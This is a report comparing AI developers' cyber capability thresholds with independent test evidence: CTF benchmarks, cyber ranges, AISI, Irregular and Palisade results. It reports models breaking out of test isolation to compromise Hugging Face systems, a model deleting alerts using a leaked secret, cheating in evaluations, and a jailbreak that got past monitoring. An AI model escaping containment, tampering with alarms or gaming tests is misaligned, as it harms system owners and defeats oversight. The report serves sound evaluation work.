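# AI companies' cyber capability ratings compared with independent evidence of what frontier models can attack

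## What a cyber capability rating claims, and what outside tests measure

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They write software well, and the same skill lets them find and exploit flaws in it. Defenders use that ability to repair computer systems, and attackers can use it to break in. Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks, in which they name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions they will take if a model acquires them. A cyber capability rating is a developer's formal judgment, under its own framework, of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability in attacking computers.

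The most relevant developers here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Government institutes, contractors, academics and software maintainers also gather evidence about what the same models can attack, but they rarely judge models against a company's thresholds, so their findings need some interpretation before they can be compared with the company's ratings.

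A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, such as one in a hospital booking site that lets one patient open another's file. An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability to do something the system should forbid, such as a program that copies every patient's file from that site. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds or uses it. A hardened target is a system with strong, current protections, such as a bank's payment server with every update installed and staff watching it. Frameworks and testers differ on what counts as a hardened target, which complicates comparisons later in this report.

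### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of the procedure. The company starts with a threat model, which describes how an ability could lead to severe harm. It defines "severe" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then derives a threshold from the threat model and looks for tests that would indicate when an AI model is near that threshold.

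Before a release, staff run a set of automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean attempts by human experts or an assessment by an outside evaluator. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group receives a Safeguards Report and judges whether the planned protections reduce the risk enough. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, overseen by a committee of the board.

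Test scores alone do not determine a rating. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The company can also act before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quoted it as planning as though each new model could reach the lower of its two cyber thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the upper threshold for a coming model, Astra. The following month it gave Astra that rating, the first time it had rated a model at that level. Being unable to rule out a capability is different from finding that a model has it, because it depends on the state of the evidence as well as on the model.

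A rating also describes the model's ability before safeguards. It doesn't cover whether a customer can get that ability out of the product, which the Safeguards Report has to address.

### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four grades for cybersecurity, and OpenAI described its estimates of the boundaries between them as speculative. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in how the framework worked in practice. Google DeepMind has a single critical capability level for cyber, its term for a point at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards, and a lower alert threshold. The table paraphrases the wording.

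| Framework | Level | Cyber ability at that level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Low | Useful to attackers only for chores such as translation or data analysis | Release allowed |
| | Medium | Makes skilled operators much faster at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time | Release allowed |
| | High | Unaided, builds demonstration exploits of high value against hardened targets, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | No release unless safeguards bring the grade down to medium |
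| | Critical | Unaided, builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects, or invents and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | No further development unless safeguards bring the grade down to high |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Safeguards before release; security controls during development |
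| | Critical | As in 2023, but the zero-day exploits need only cover many hardened, critical, real-world systems | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Alert threshold | A sign that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment | Closer assessment and a response plan |
| | Cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Review of a written safety argument before outside release; protection of the model against theft |
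| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

OpenAI changed the meaning of "High" between the 2023 and 2025 versions of its framework. The 2023 version described scarce, expensive exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. The 2025 version refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which looks like an easier bar to meet. The 2023 version also based release decisions on grades given to the model with its safeguards in place, so good safeguards could lower a grade. Since 2025 the rating has covered capability alone, and OpenAI can release a High model if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

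The change to Critical matters more for anyone trying to check a rating from outside. A sample of tests could support a claim that a model finds working exploits in *many* hardened systems, but no finite set could show that it does so in *all* software. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or list them. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, says that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone guiding each step. This is the zero-day half of the definition. A model can also be rated Critical by meeting only the other half, which concerns devising new attack strategies. The wording may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

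Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to the critical level. It sets an alert threshold because a model could reach the critical level between full assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how near it is to the critical level. If they judge the model still distant and the risk acceptable, the response may include resetting the threshold. A model can therefore set off the alert without having reached the critical level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe risks, though none of them covers cyber so far.

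Google DeepMind's definition of the critical level is harder to test than either of OpenAI's. A model reaches that level when its "uplift" adds expected harm "at severe scale". "Uplift" means help beyond what an attacker would have without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how many attackers there are and how fast defenders respond, as well as on the model. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

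Anthropic does not appear ever to have had a formal cyber threshold in its main policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed "Cyber Operations" among the abilities to keep under assessment, but set no threshold or required safeguards for it. The policy described these abilities as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic reasoned that they might need stronger protection, or might not, given their value to defenders. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, goes back to September 2023 and records no cyber threshold being added or removed.

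Anthropic does still assess cyber risk. To comply with a California transparency law, it publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has a tiered system for evaluating risks that include cyber offence. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, acknowledges that thresholds for advanced cyber threats are hard to set and evaluate, though every member firm names these threats as a key risk. Naming a risk commits a company to much less than setting a threshold does. Anthropic's scaling policy has no High or Critical cyber rating for an outsider to compare with a test result, so the outsider has to look at what the company decided to release, and to whom.

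### What happens in a test

The most common cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that ends when the solver recovers a hidden string, the flag. For example, a task might be a practice website with one planted flaw that the solver must exploit to reach the flag. A benchmark collects many such tasks, and a model's score is the share it solves. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, the benchmark is saturated, and its scores no longer distinguish those models.

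A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack. For example, a range might simulate a company with thirty machines, where the model starts with one clerk's account and succeeds if it reaches the payroll records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses both kinds of test. It has tested seven language models on two ranges that it built for the purpose.

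Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through tools, prompts, time and computing budget. A model that fails a puzzle in ten minutes may solve it with a day and better tools. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changed how difficult a task the models could solve, and even how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. Working with Irregular, a security firm, it also found that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do in a test (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability.

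Safeguards-off testing disables a model's refusals and misuse filters to measure what it can do, regardless of what the public could get it to do. For example, the test version tries to break into a mock network when asked, while the released version might refuse. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a variant that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software. The method has risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber evaluations in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

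A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score is therefore somewhat suspect if nobody has read the transcripts behind it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Outside evidence is much better at showing that a company rated a model too low than that it rated one too high. If a model breaks into a system in a fair test, it is capable of doing so, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability, too small a budget, or a refusal.

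Benchmarks are inexpensive to run, repeatable, and put different developers' models under the same conditions. They are good evidence that a model has the component skills of an attacker, but weak evidence that it can attack hardened targets, because every puzzle is built to have a solution and a real system may not have one. A model with a very high score could be at the High or Critical level, and could probably also be below both.

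Cyber ranges come closer to the "end-to-end" language in OpenAI's thresholds, since the model has to complete many steps in sequence and recover from its own mistakes. The significance of a success depends on whether the machines had current protections, whether anyone was defending them, and whether noisy intrusions were penalized. Full control of a poorly defended network is relevant to the High threshold at most.

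In a competition, teams working under common rules build whole systems around one or more models. The results show what the technology can do when skilled engineers have months to prepare, and few evaluators can elicit capabilities that thoroughly. But a rating applies to one model, and it is often hard to tell how much of a winning entry's performance came from the model and how much from the engineering.

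Recorded attacks involve real victims with real defences, which simulations lack. They are also the hardest evidence to interpret. A human operator usually chose the targets and may have done the difficult parts. Investigators can study only detected campaigns, and the developer often holds the logs and writes the account. A year with few recorded attacks is weak evidence that models lack the capability, because safeguards may have worked or attackers may have had easier options. The Hugging Face breach is unusual because it was a real intrusion with no human attacker behind it.

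When a maintainer confirms a vulnerability that an AI system reported, someone with no stake in the model's reputation has checked that the flaw is real. If the maintainer did not already know about the flaw, the system found a zero-day. This is evidence that the system meets the "identify" part of OpenAI's Critical definition, but it does not show whether the system can "develop functional exploits", since many real flaws never yield a working exploit. Counts of confirmed flaws also omit the false reports and the hours people spent sorting through them.

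None of these tests directly measures the top of the scale. An outside evaluator cannot lawfully use a model to attack power grids or banks without the owners' consent, so evidence about "many hardened real-world critical systems" will mostly come from tests on stand-ins. Google DeepMind's threshold is even harder to test directly because it depends on expected harm. Test results can inform an estimate of that harm, but the company currently makes the estimate.

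### Who pays, who grants access, who may publish

Outside tests are run under several quite different arrangements. Irregular, the firm that worked with AISI on token budgets, tests models for developers as a contractor. The developer pays, supplies the model and, unless the contract provides otherwise, decides what to publish. In return, a contractor can get access that most outsiders cannot, to a model before its release and possibly with the safeguards off.

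AISI is publicly funded and publishes under its own name. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the two have tested models jointly. Neither depends on developers for income, but both depend on them for early access to closed models. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company that disliked its results could presumably stop cooperating, which gives an institute some reason to be tactful. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and run them.

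Academics who build benchmarks are the freest to publish but usually have the worst access to models. Unless a developer makes special arrangements, they test the commercial version after release, with its refusals intact and on a university budget. All of these conditions lower scores. Developers often run the academics' benchmarks themselves and report the results, in which case only the questions are independent.

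Of the three companies' frameworks, Anthropic's sets the strictest standard of independence. External reviewers of its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Their revenue and success also may not depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them, which rules out a contractor whose only clients are AI developers. Reviewers may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. But the policy requires such a review only when the trust that helps govern Anthropic asks for one, or when a report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and redactions have removed important information from the public version. The review also concerns the company's reasoning about risk more than hands-on cyber testing.

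The other two companies promise less. OpenAI commits to seeking outside capability tests only if it decides that a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind may involve outsiders "where appropriate". A commentary on the current version of DeepMind's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The same objection largely applies to OpenAI.

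An outside test's independence also depends on its timing. If a company commissions a test and reads the result before deciding on a rating, the test is part of the evidence for that rating, so it is unsurprising that the two agree. Agreement supports the rating more strongly when the result comes later, from a tester who had no part in the decision.

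## OpenAI's December 2025 warning and the capture-the-flag scores behind it

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned in a blog post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, that its models might soon reach High cyber capability. The evidence it gave the public was that GPT-5 had scored 27% on capture-the-flag puzzles in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, had scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to keep improving in the same way, so it was planning as though each of them could reach High. It did not rate any existing model High or say when the first might come.

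One reason to take the warning seriously was OpenAI's earlier one about biological weapons. Axios noted that OpenAI issued that warning in June 2025 and rated ChatGPT Agent, released the next month, High in that domain.

OpenAI's description of High in the post differs from the one in its framework. In the post, a High model can develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The post sets a higher bar for exploits than the framework, under which a model qualifies if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which need not be zero-days or in well-defended systems. For whole operations, the framework requires a model to automate the attack, while the post requires only that it help, though it also requires stealth,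 which isn't in the framework. OpenAI's formal assessments use the framework's wording, so the post is probably best read as a loose paraphrase. Still, someone who had read only the post would expect a High model to be able to break into well-defended systems, and a model can qualify without that ability.

Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the "forcing function" was the models' growing ability to work for long periods. A model that can work for hours can try one approach after another until something works. Matin said these brute-force attacks are easier to defend against: "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." If he is right, much of the recent improvement was in a kind of attack that would fail against the well-defended systems mentioned in the post's description of High.

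### The test behind the two scores

The post gives no details of the test, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes what is presumably the same one. The tasks are public puzzles that OpenAI's in-house expert judged to be of professional difficulty, and each requires chaining at least two exploitation steps. The model works on a Linux machine with common attack tools installed.

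OpenAI runs 16 attempts at each puzzle and reports pass@12, which is roughly the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, because a model that solves a puzzle in one attempt out of ten has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). That is reasonable for finding the limit of a model's ability, but an intruder who failed nine times out of ten against a real company would risk setting off alarms.

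A large part of the rise from 27% to 76% came from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to sustain long tasks, which OpenAI named as one of the primary causes of the improvement. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and earlier models tended to fill that window with the output of their own commands. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to condense its work so far and continue in a fresh window, which the company calls compaction. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in the tests. The ability to sustain long tasks also helps attackers, so the gain was real, but the scores probably overstate how much better the model had become at hacking.

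The model's 76% was also below the capture-the-flag score that OpenAI had set as a sign of possible High capability. The model fell short on consistency too, occasionally making mistakes on relatively simple flaws. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating. It also asked for harder tests and for the company to consider whether AI could cause severe cyber harm by routes other than the two in the framework. In the same card, dated 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", so the December post mainly repeated that forecast for a wider audience.

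The contractor Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and concluded that it was about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular also concluded that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. However, Irregular had too little time to experiment with compaction, the feature that had helped most in OpenAI's tests.

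In August, the results had differed in the opposite direction. OpenAI had found GPT-5 no better than its predecessor, o3, on OpenAI's own puzzles, while Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, had seen GPT-5 complete several challenges that o3 had failed. So twice within four months, the developer's and the contractor's test results had differed on whether a new model was better at hacking than the last one. A single puzzle score depends so much on the choice of tasks and on elicitation that even a 49-point jump needs support from another test.

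### The first model treated as High

OpenAI's system cards from April 2025 onwards no longer use the "low" and "medium" grades and record only whether a model reached High. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even versions of the open-weight models that OpenAI had deliberately trained for misuse performed comparably to o3, and that neither reached High. OpenAI also rated GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below High, though it described GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cybersecurity.

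The change came on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out the reasoning. After studying past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, the company concluded that each had required three skills, and it chose a test for each:

- For discovering advanced exploits, it used the professional capture-the-flag set.
- For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of known flaws in real web applications.
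- For automating an attack from start to finish, it used its own cyber range.

OpenAI called excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Falling short on any one of them rules out the rating, but passing all three doesn't confirm it.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI responded as a precaution, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful. Fortune (2026) quoted him calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which many readers probably took to mean that OpenAI's tests had shown the model reached High.

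GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag puzzles featured in the December warning, so those puzzles did not determine the decision. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI used 34 CVE-Bench challenges with three attempts at each, so if it ran both models the same way, the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The clear improvement was on the cyber range, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. The table compares the range results with those from Irregular, which tested all three models on its own challenges.

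| Model | OpenAI's cyber range: scenarios solved | Irregular: network attacks | Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular: evading detection | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 of 15 (no result for four) | 100% | 80% | 53% | Not High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | 68% | 75% | 52% | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | 86% | 72% | 53% | Treated as High |

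On Irregular's challenges, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that OpenAI treated as High. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, so small gaps mean little, but nobody would have concluded from these results that only GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

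Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture", which fits OpenAI's own account. But Irregular also judged that the model gave moderately skilled attackers a notable boost and eased bottlenecks, especially in finding and exploiting flaws. Three months earlier, it had described the help from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "limited assistance". The framework's basic test for High is whether a model removes bottlenecks, so Irregular's overall assessment supports the precaution better than its scores do.

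The most direct outside evidence on whether a model can discover operationally relevant vulnerabilities came from CAISI, the US government's testing body. Its experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for unknown flaws in real open- and closed-source software, and the model found some. It was still producing new results after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. However, the public account is a few sentences in OpenAI's system card, which omit how many flaws were found, how serious they were, and how much the experts contributed.

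The rating required OpenAI to add safeguards before release. OpenAI trained the model not to help with harmful actions, set up automated monitoring of conversations, and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. AISI tested a version with the monitor switched on and, in about ten hours, developed a jailbreak, a message that gets around a model's protections. The jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries allowed for each. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected to detect and ban people who used such methods.

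### The complaint about missing safeguards

Five days after the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework calls for when a company uses a High cyber model internally. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities. The complaint was not about the rating or protection against hackers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so violating the framework could also violate the law.

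OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

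Parts of OpenAI's own card support the critics' case. The company conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only after the fact, would not be adequate for the kind of Safeguards Report at issue. And it applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It took precautions for cyber capability because it could not rule out High, but went without them for autonomy because it lacked evidence of that ability. Yet elsewhere in the card, OpenAI wrote that the cyber range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In its defense, OpenAI reported that its monitoring had given some indication that the model was not inclined to misbehave.

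No public ruling has settled the matter. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on any investigation, or confirm or deny that one existed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gave the Midas Project's side and pointed out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released. In July 2026, after other OpenAI models had broken out of their tests, Fortune (2026) cited the episode as an earlier case of experts questioning the same safeguard.

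### Cybench, from eleven minutes to a perfect score

OpenAI chose its own puzzles, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce the 27% and 76% scores. The best-known public equivalent is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which uses 40 professional-level tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics and other skills. The Stanford team wrote a solution script for each task to confirm that it could be solved.

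The benchmark's best feature is its measure of difficulty, which is the time the first human team needed to solve each task during the competition. Many benchmarks rely on an expert's opinion instead. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they predicted the models' results well. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without step-by-step guidance, none of them solved a task that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes, but most attempts at tasks with shorter times succeeded.

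Those results are now out of date, and Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks published scores, lists 38% for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a month later. Anthropic then reported much higher scores in its system cards. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%.

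These numbers are hard to read as a single curve. Anthropic left out five of the 40 tasks for technical reasons, so a perfect score covers 35. The figures may also come from different testing set-ups. The notes describe Opus 4.6's 100% as a single-attempt success rate, but AI World describes it as the result with thirty tries, a much easier standard. The tasks are also public, so a model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have read worked solutions to all of them. In 2024, seven of the eight models could not have memorized the answers to nearly half the tasks, because those tasks were newer than the models' training data.

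None of this is likely to explain away the whole rise. Live competitions with unpublished tasks point in the same direction.

### GPT-5 against human teams

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, entered GPT-5 in three online capture-the-flag competitions in 2025. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported the results on 7 November, a month before OpenAI's warning. The organizers wrote new challenges for each event, so GPT-5 could not have seen the answers.

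In the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest events, GPT-5 finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, ahead of 93% of them. It was in the top three for a third of the event. In two other competitions, it finished 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518. GPT-5 solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes. The median time among the human teams that solved it was almost six hours, although the fastest team took 25 minutes.

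GPT-5's result is impressive but narrower than "ahead of 93% of humans" suggests. The 93% refers to teams in one event, and open online competitions attract many casual entrants. The team ranked third in the world came 24th, just above GPT-5, so final places in this event were a poor guide to teams' overall strength. GPT-5 solved a total of ten challenges across all three competitions. It also had simple help from the researchers, who pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding tool, and showed the model the error message when an answer failed. The model did the difficult reasoning, but people handled the interaction with the outside world, which is a large part of a real attack.

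GPT-5 also scored 27% on OpenAI's puzzles, and OpenAI judged it to be below High. Palisade's results probably look stronger partly because it used GPT-5 Pro, a version that uses more computing on each answer, for the solutions it describes in detail, while OpenAI's card covers the standard reasoning version. A model that scores 27% on one set of puzzles can also place high in a competition where most teams solve very little. Either way, an ordinary subscription and a prompt of a few sentences were enough to get strong results from a model that had looked unremarkable in its developer's tests, so on this evidence OpenAI is right to treat its scores as lower bounds.

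Reworr and colleagues at Palisade wrote that AI still needed human guidance and supporting software to link individual exploits into a complete campaign, and they did not conclude that GPT-5 could attack real organizations alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision not to rate GPT-5 High for cyber capability.

### The UK institute's trends report

Eight days after OpenAI's warning, AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of testing, covering more than 30 systems. AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed about half. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically calls for more than ten years' experience.

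AISI also estimated how long a task models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need. The length at which models succeed half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI presented that figure as an upper bound on the doubling time, and by February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, The Decoder reported.

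These findings from AISI, which doesn't sell models, support the direction of OpenAI's warning but don't test the warning itself. AISI combined its results across models instead of reporting on each one, and it did not judge any model against a company's threshold. It covered models released up to October 2025, a month too early to include the one that scored 76%. The UK government's press release on the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stresses that these were controlled tests and not an assessment of real-world risk.

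Models did much worse when AISI tested them on whole attacks. AISI built a cyber range with nine flags, each requiring a sequence of actions, and published results for only the first three. Models increasingly reached the easiest of these but rarely the other two, even though AISI tested each flag separately, so they didn't have to complete the whole chain. The range results suggested that models were still some way from automating an attack on even an undefended network, although AISI's apprentice-level results alone might have made High seem close.

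AISI warned that it might be underestimating the models. It spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, without changing the model itself, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. That gain is modest compared with the difference between 27% and 76%. With the improved set-up, the model needed about 13% of the tokens to match an earlier result.

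### How far a puzzle score can support a High rating

In a capture-the-flag task, no defenders are watching the system, so a noisy attempt has no consequences, and the solver can stop once it has the flag instead of sustaining a long operation. The framework's definition of High concerns attacks at scale, which require a model to do the same thing repeatedly without getting caught. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in both of its Codex cards, writing that puzzles test only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills".

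OpenAI's cyber range gives a small indication of how much defenders matter. In one scenario, a model that sets off too many alarms is temporarily locked out. GPT-5.3-Codex set off the alarms, then found a secret that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed in the test's logs and used it to delete the alerts. A resourceful attacker might do the same, so the result is some evidence of the model's ability to attack. But once OpenAI closed that hole, the model could not get past the intended defences. OpenAI also noted that none of its scenarios yet amounted to a hardened target.

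A mid-2026 comparison shows the size of the gap more clearly because it involves a single model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the models discussed here, scored 96.3% on the professional puzzle set, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. It averaged 31.71% without hints, and 46.34% with the most concrete hints, on the simulated company networks in the *AgentCyberRange* benchmark (2026). The tests differ in several ways, including the number of attempts allowed, so the difference between the scores is not a precise measure. But the results show that a model can solve nearly every professional puzzle and still fail at most of what an intruder has to do inside a network.

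Capture-the-flag scores bear more directly on the other route to High, the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Many of the tasks require this on a small scale, but the solver knows in advance that there is a flaw to find. CAISI's search for unknown bugs in real software did not have this weakness, so its brief result is better evidence about whether a model meets High than any of the percentages.

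In December 2025, the capture-the-flag scores were still useful only for ruling out a High rating. OpenAI treated a strong score as necessary for High, so a weak one was a reason to withhold the rating, and it used the 76% score this way. That stops working once every new model passes. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, on tests "intended to be challenging for years" that models had saturated in months. For a model that scores 96%, the rating has to rest entirely on other evidence.

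## Google DeepMind's early-warning flags for Gemini

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest puzzles in Google DeepMind's cyber tests. That put it over the alert threshold, which is set below the critical capability level to give warning before a model reaches it. The company also tried the model on 13 longer and more realistic challenges. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that it was still below the critical level. Two earlier models and at least one later model also crossed the alert threshold, but none of these four models reached the critical level.

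### Where the challenges come from

The tests follow a method that a Google DeepMind team published in March 2025. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks. Finding a zero-day can take experts months, and if AI did part of that work, many more people could afford a sophisticated attack. The team wanted tests that would track this cost the way an inflation index tracks prices, using a "basket" of typical attacks instead of groceries.

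To fill the basket, the team studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past breaches. They picked seven types of attack that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a site's database
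- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks

They then divided attacks into seven standard stages, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage, and looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill. They drew on breach records from Mandiant, Google's security firm, and on experts' cost estimates for past attacks. Bottlenecks matter because speeding up the other stages saves little. If a gang needs three months to break in and an afternoon to copy the files, a model that only helps with the copying hardly shortens the attack.

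The team chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges that test skills needed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the unpublished library of Pattern Labs, the contractor now called Irregular, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, a risk with public sets such as Cybench.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the first model tested, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could not give attackers any breakthrough ability.

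The model did best at staying hidden, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6%. The team suggested that staying hidden depends less on long sequences of error-free commands. OpenAI's models later showed the opposite pattern on Irregular's challenges, so the result probably reflects this model and these tasks more than AI in general.

The team aimed to produce a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much a model would save an attacker, but the results they reported for Gemini were mostly success rates. Someone still has to judge how much money or time a 40% success rate, for example, would save an attacker.

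### From a score to an alert

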